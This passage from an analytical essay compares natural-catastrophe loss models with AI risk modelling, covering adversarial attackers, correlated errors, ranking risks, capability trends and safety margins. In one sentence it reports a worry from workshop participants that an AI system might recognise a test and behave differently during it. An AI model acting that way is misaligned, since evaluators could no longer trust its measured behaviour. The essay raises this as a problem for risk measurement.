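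Insurers may also overrate their clients' precautions. Trout and colleagues cite a survey in which nearly half of Lloyd's underwriters thought their policyholders managed AI risk adequately. In a separate survey, only one in five businesses reported a mature system for governing autonomous AI agents. The surveys had different respondents and questions, so the gap is suggestive at most.

### Opponents, missing records and a moving hazard

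Unlike hurricanes, attackers look for the weakest defense. Suppose criminals break into a company by a route that works 10% of the time, and know another that works 8% of the time. The company then secures the first route so that it works only 2% of the time. A model that assumes the criminals keep using the first route predicts that successful attacks will fall by 80%. If they switch routes, successful attacks fall by only 20%, and the remaining harm is four times what the model predicted.

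Jackson and colleagues point out that attackers and defenders respond to each other even within a single attack, which may last for weeks. Participants in their workshop also worried that an AI system might recognise a test and behave differently during it. If so, the measurements used in a risk model could be wrong in a way that wind-speed readings cannot.

Attackers also make model errors harder to find, because publishing a detailed attack model might help them. A hurricane modeller can publish every detail without making hurricanes worse. The workshop participants favoured sharing general findings widely and restricting detailed scenarios and numbers to trusted bodies. Florida's hurricane commission already reviews trade secrets in closed sessions, so independent review can work this way, but fewer people have a chance to spot mistakes.

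Before Tohoku, earthquake modellers could have checked their magnitude ceilings against the speed of the Pacific plate. There is no similar quantity for checking how much harm an AI system could do. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) notes that AI developers fit their systems to data instead of designing each part, so they have no blueprint for predicting how the systems will behave. There is also little history to learn from, and outside researchers often cannot examine the systems closely.

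The hazard from AI is also changing much faster than the climate or the coast. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, reported for METR that time horizons, which measure the length of tasks AI systems can handle, were doubling about every 3.6 months. At that pace they grow tenfold in a year (2^(12/3.6) ≈ 10). Verisk's 100-year global loss rose by about 11% a year between 2021 and 2026, partly because Verisk revised its models. An AI risk model may therefore be much more out of date after a year than a hurricane model, because it may describe systems that could handle only tasks a tenth as long as current systems can.

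Task length does not measure harm, and benchmarks may exaggerate what AI does in practice. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared estimates based on METR's measurements with the task lengths that OpenAI and Google reported from their internal work. At an 80% success rate, the benchmark-based estimates were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. If those internal figures are typical, a risk model that used the benchmark trend unadjusted would greatly overstate what AI can do in messy real settings.

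### Objections to the argument

The baseline measures errors in the size of a loss after an event has happened, but for an AI catastrophe the larger question is whether it will happen at all. This is a fair criticism, and it limits what the baseline can do. Of the 22 first estimates in the sample of disasters since 2017, 20 were within a factor of 2.4 of the later loss. Suppose an AI loss is uncertain by the same factor and its yearly probability by a factor of 10. If the two errors are independent, they combine on a logarithmic scale:

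√((ln 2.4)² + (ln 10)²) ≈ 2.46, and e^2.46 ≈ 12

The average annual loss is then uncertain by a factor of about 12, and nearly all of that uncertainty comes from the probability. Raising the error in the loss from a factor of 2.4 to a factor of 4 would raise the total only to about 15. The baseline is still useful as a minimum unless errors in probability and size tend to offset each other, because normally they add. Modellers estimating natural catastrophe losses also already knew roughly where the storm had gone and how strong it was, an advantage that forecasters of AI losses lack.

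The record also includes errors in both directions. The hurricane models for 2006 to 2010 and the first estimates for Hurricane Milton were far too high, so "at least as large" can only mean that the range should be wider on both sides. Forecasts of AI progress have a similarly mixed record. In January 2026 Cotra forecast a longest time horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year, with an 80% chance that it would be no more than about 40. By early March she considered this much too low. In November METR put the best public systems at up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks. The two sets of tasks are not strictly comparable, but her original forecast no longer looks poor. The apparent error depended on when it was measured, as it did with Hurricane Irma.

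An AI risk estimate that omits scenarios can still be too high if it overstates the scenarios it includes. Suppose the modelled scenarios add up to $10 billion a year and make up 60% of the true risk. If each estimate is accurate, the true total is $16.7 billion. If each is twice too high, the modelled scenarios really cost $5 billion and the true total is $8.3 billion, so the $10 billion estimate is not a lower bound. The modeller's interests may also affect whether an estimate is too high or too low. Jackson and colleagues expect AI developers to have strong commercial reasons to present their risks as small, whereas Florida insurers used high hurricane rates to justify higher prices.

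Policy limits cap what insurers pay, which makes some insured AI losses easier to bound than a hurricane's. Two insurers listed by Leung and colleagues sell AI liability cover of up to $25 million and $50 million. For an ordinary failure, such as a chatbot giving one client bad advice, the limit bounds the insurer's loss with little need for a model. But it doesn't limit the harm itself. California's AI safety law counts an event as catastrophic if it causes more than 50 deaths or more than $1 billion of damage, and a $50 million policy would cover at most 5% of the damage at that $1 billion threshold. Insurers paid only 16% of the direct economic loss at Tohoku, so a forecast of their payments would have been a poor guide to the total damage.

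The best reason to expect smaller errors is that people can test and repair what they build. A developer can attack its own AI system, fix the flaws and withdraw a bad version, whereas nobody can stage a magnitude 9.0 earthquake as a test. Modellers of ordinary attacks can also learn from failed predictions. If a model predicts a tenfold rise in damage and the yearly figures show no effect, Murray and colleagues would count that as strong evidence against the model.

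But engineers could also test and repair the New Orleans floodwalls, and they appear to have misread their own load test. With AI systems, each repair or new version also makes earlier test results less relevant. Outsiders may not see the results either. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how far AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, a leading AI developer. Anthropic let METR publish its main conclusions about risk but redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying this evidence could help other developers. A risk modeller elsewhere would have to rely on METR's judgement, much as insurers rely on a modelling firm.

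Natural catastrophe models have improved, and AI risk models may too, but most of the improvements came after a disaster and took time. AIR added tsunamis to its Japanese model in July 2013, 28 months after Tohoku. If AI time horizons kept doubling every 3.6 months, they would grow about 220-fold in 28 months. Modellers of ordinary cyber attacks can learn faster because new attacks happen every day. Modellers of an AI catastrophe would have to make an update like AIR's before the first one happens.

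### Five uncertain steps

In an AI risk model, the errors in each step also matter less than whether they occur together. Suppose an analyst multiplies five factors to get a central estimate of $100 million for the yearly harm from one kind of attack. Each factor's true value has a 90% chance of lying between half and twice its estimate.

If the errors are unrelated, some factors will be too high and others too low, so the errors partly cancel. The combined uncertainty is then:

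2^√5 ≈ 4.7

If the errors all move together, nothing cancels, and the combined uncertainty is 2^5 = 32. For cases in between, let r be the correlation between the errors in any two factors, with 0 meaning unrelated and 1 meaning that they always move together. The combined factor is:

2^√(5 + 20r)

The table applies this formula to the $100 million estimate, on the assumption that the errors follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale.

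| Correlation between errors | Combined factor | 90% range for yearly harm | Average yearly harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.1 | 3.3 | $30m–$330m | $130m |
| 0 | 4.7 | $21m–$470m | $160m |
| 0.2 | 8 | $13m–$800m | $220m |
| 0.5 | 15 | $7m–$1.5bn | $380m |
| 1 | 32 | $3m–$3.2bn | $920m |

Even a weak correlation of 0.2 widens the range considerably. Correlation also raises the average, because it adds more dollars to the largest outcomes than it takes from the smallest. An analyst who assumes the errors are independent when they move together would report an average of $160 million, about a sixth of the right figure.

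Most current AI risk models assume that their factors are independent, which Jackson and colleagues say is rarely justified. An AI system that is good at writing malicious software is probably also good at hiding it from security tools, so an analyst who underestimates one ability is likely to underestimate the other. Murray and colleagues draw all the factors in each simulation round from one expert, but this does not capture an error that all the experts share.

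Errors can also offset each other. Attackers who prepare more carefully may succeed more often but launch fewer attacks, and a model that ignores this trade-off will exaggerate the extremes. *Probability Bound Analysis for Dependence Uncertainty in Risk and Decision Models* (2026) treats independence as an assumption that modellers must justify like any other, because errors can compound as well as offset each other.

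The example suits counts, costs and small probabilities better than large probabilities, because a step that already has a 65% chance of success cannot become twice as likely. Experts in the study by Murray and colleagues also disagreed much more about AI's effect on counts and costs (the number of attackers, the number of attempts and the damage) than about probabilities.

### Ranking risks and estimating their size

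After Katrina, Lalonde told actuaries that catastrophe models were "robust tools for estimating relative risk", but that users had to make their own adjustments to estimate absolute losses. AI risk modellers now take a similar position. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact figures for decisions and offer comparisons instead. For example, in their models AI helps attackers more with breaking in, running malicious code and causing the final damage than with the other eleven stages of an attack. Jackson and colleagues add that two models could disagree widely about yearly damage and still agree on which of three safety measures would help most, and that this agreement may matter more than accuracy.

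A model can make large errors and still rank losses correctly, because an error shared by all its estimates does not change their order. For example, leaving out demand surge might make every loss 30% too low. In Lalonde's Katrina figures, AIR's estimates for the four named states were between 14% too low and 45% too high, but they ranked the states in the same order as the PCS totals did.

That was an easy test, because each state's loss was at least 1.5 times the next one's. RMS's estimates for Tohoku did worse. The midpoints of its ranges put life insurance losses above home insurance losses, but the reported home losses were more than three times the life losses. Errors that affect one item and not another do not cancel in a comparison. A model without tsunamis could correctly rank two inland factories by risk, yet wrongly rank a factory on the beach below one in the hills.

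The same reasoning applies to ranking AI scenarios. Suppose one scenario's estimated harm is three times another's, and each estimate is uncertain by a factor of 4.7, as in the independent case above. If the two errors are unrelated, the scenario with the higher estimate has roughly an 80% chance of being more harmful. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, the chance rises to about 88%. Estimates for scenarios that depend on the same AI abilities share some of their errors, so those scenarios are easier to rank against each other than unrelated ones, such as a cyber attack and a biological one.

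Some rankings depend on choices that no data can settle. *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* (2026) describes a public website that grades AI models on several risks. Users choose how much weight to give a model's capability relative to its measured behaviour, and this choice can change the ranking substantially. A ranking that holds for all reasonable weights is much stronger evidence than one that appears for a single weight.

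Insurers need to know the absolute level of risk to decide how much capital to hold, and regulators need it to judge whether the least dangerous option is safe enough. Even a perfect ranking does not provide it. Jackson and colleagues suggest that setting limits on acceptable risk may call for conservative assumptions and upper-bound estimates, while rough or lower-bound estimates may be enough for choosing between safety measures.

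### Widening ranges, listing exclusions and adding margins

A loss estimate for an attack or an AI failure should have a range of at least a factor of 2.4 either way, because recent first estimates of natural disaster losses needed a range that wide to contain the actual loss nine times in ten. Estimates of yearly harm need a wider range because they also depend on the probability of the event. Analysts should move the centre of the range only to correct for a known omission with an estimated size, such as the tsunami's share of the Tohoku loss.

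The analyst should then calculate the result twice, once with independent errors and once with errors that move together. If the decision is the same both times, the dependence does not matter. If it differs, the analyst should study the dependence before refining anything else. Small models make this easier. Jackson and colleagues point out that five factors have ten pairs that might be related and ten factors have 45, so each added factor brings more relationships to estimate or ignore.

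A second model helps if it starts from different assumptions, unlike the earthquake models that shared the same Japanese hazard maps. Jackson and colleagues suggest averaging several models, as weather forecasters do, with more weight on those that have predicted well. Forecasters can check their weights against the next day's weather, but nobody can test models of AI catastrophes that way, so the spread between the models is more informative than a weighted average.

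Every estimate should come with a list of what it leaves out. For an AI risk model, the list should include the types of attack and loss it does not cover, the highest level of AI ability it has estimates for, and the date of the defences it describes. Each item needs an estimated size or the words "not estimated", because readers tend to treat a blank as zero. METR did something similar with the Anthropic redactions by publishing a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), written for a hypothetical AI developer, includes open-ended testing for unexpected behaviour to find omissions that nobody has thought to list.

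Safety margins matter most when an estimate decides whether a risk is acceptable. The European Union's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), a voluntary guide to complying with the EU's AI law, builds safety margins into its risk tiers, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The Code also calls for developers to use "state of the art" risk modelling, but Jackson and colleagues note that it does not define the term.

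Suppose a regulator sets the limit at $1 billion of harm a year and a developer's central estimate is $100 million. In the five-step example, the top of the range is $470 million if the errors are independent, so the system passes, but $1.5 billion if they have a correlation of 0.5, so it fails. The system also has to stay under the limit until the next assessment. If that is six months away and time horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months, they will be about 3.2 times as long by then. If harm grew in proportion, which nobody has established, the $470 million would become $1.5 billion, and the system would fail even with independent errors.

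Touzet and colleagues found that nuclear power, aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarines all guard against the worst outcomes by combining probability estimates with fixed requirements that rule out certain events. AI developers cannot yet offer many such guarantees, because they cannot prove from a system's design what it will do, and Touzet and colleagues call for research into systems whose safety people can verify. Some fixed limits don't need that research and hold even if every probability in the model is wrong. For example, an insurer can cap its total payments for the failure of any one AI provider, and a company can refuse to connect an AI system to equipment that it must never control.
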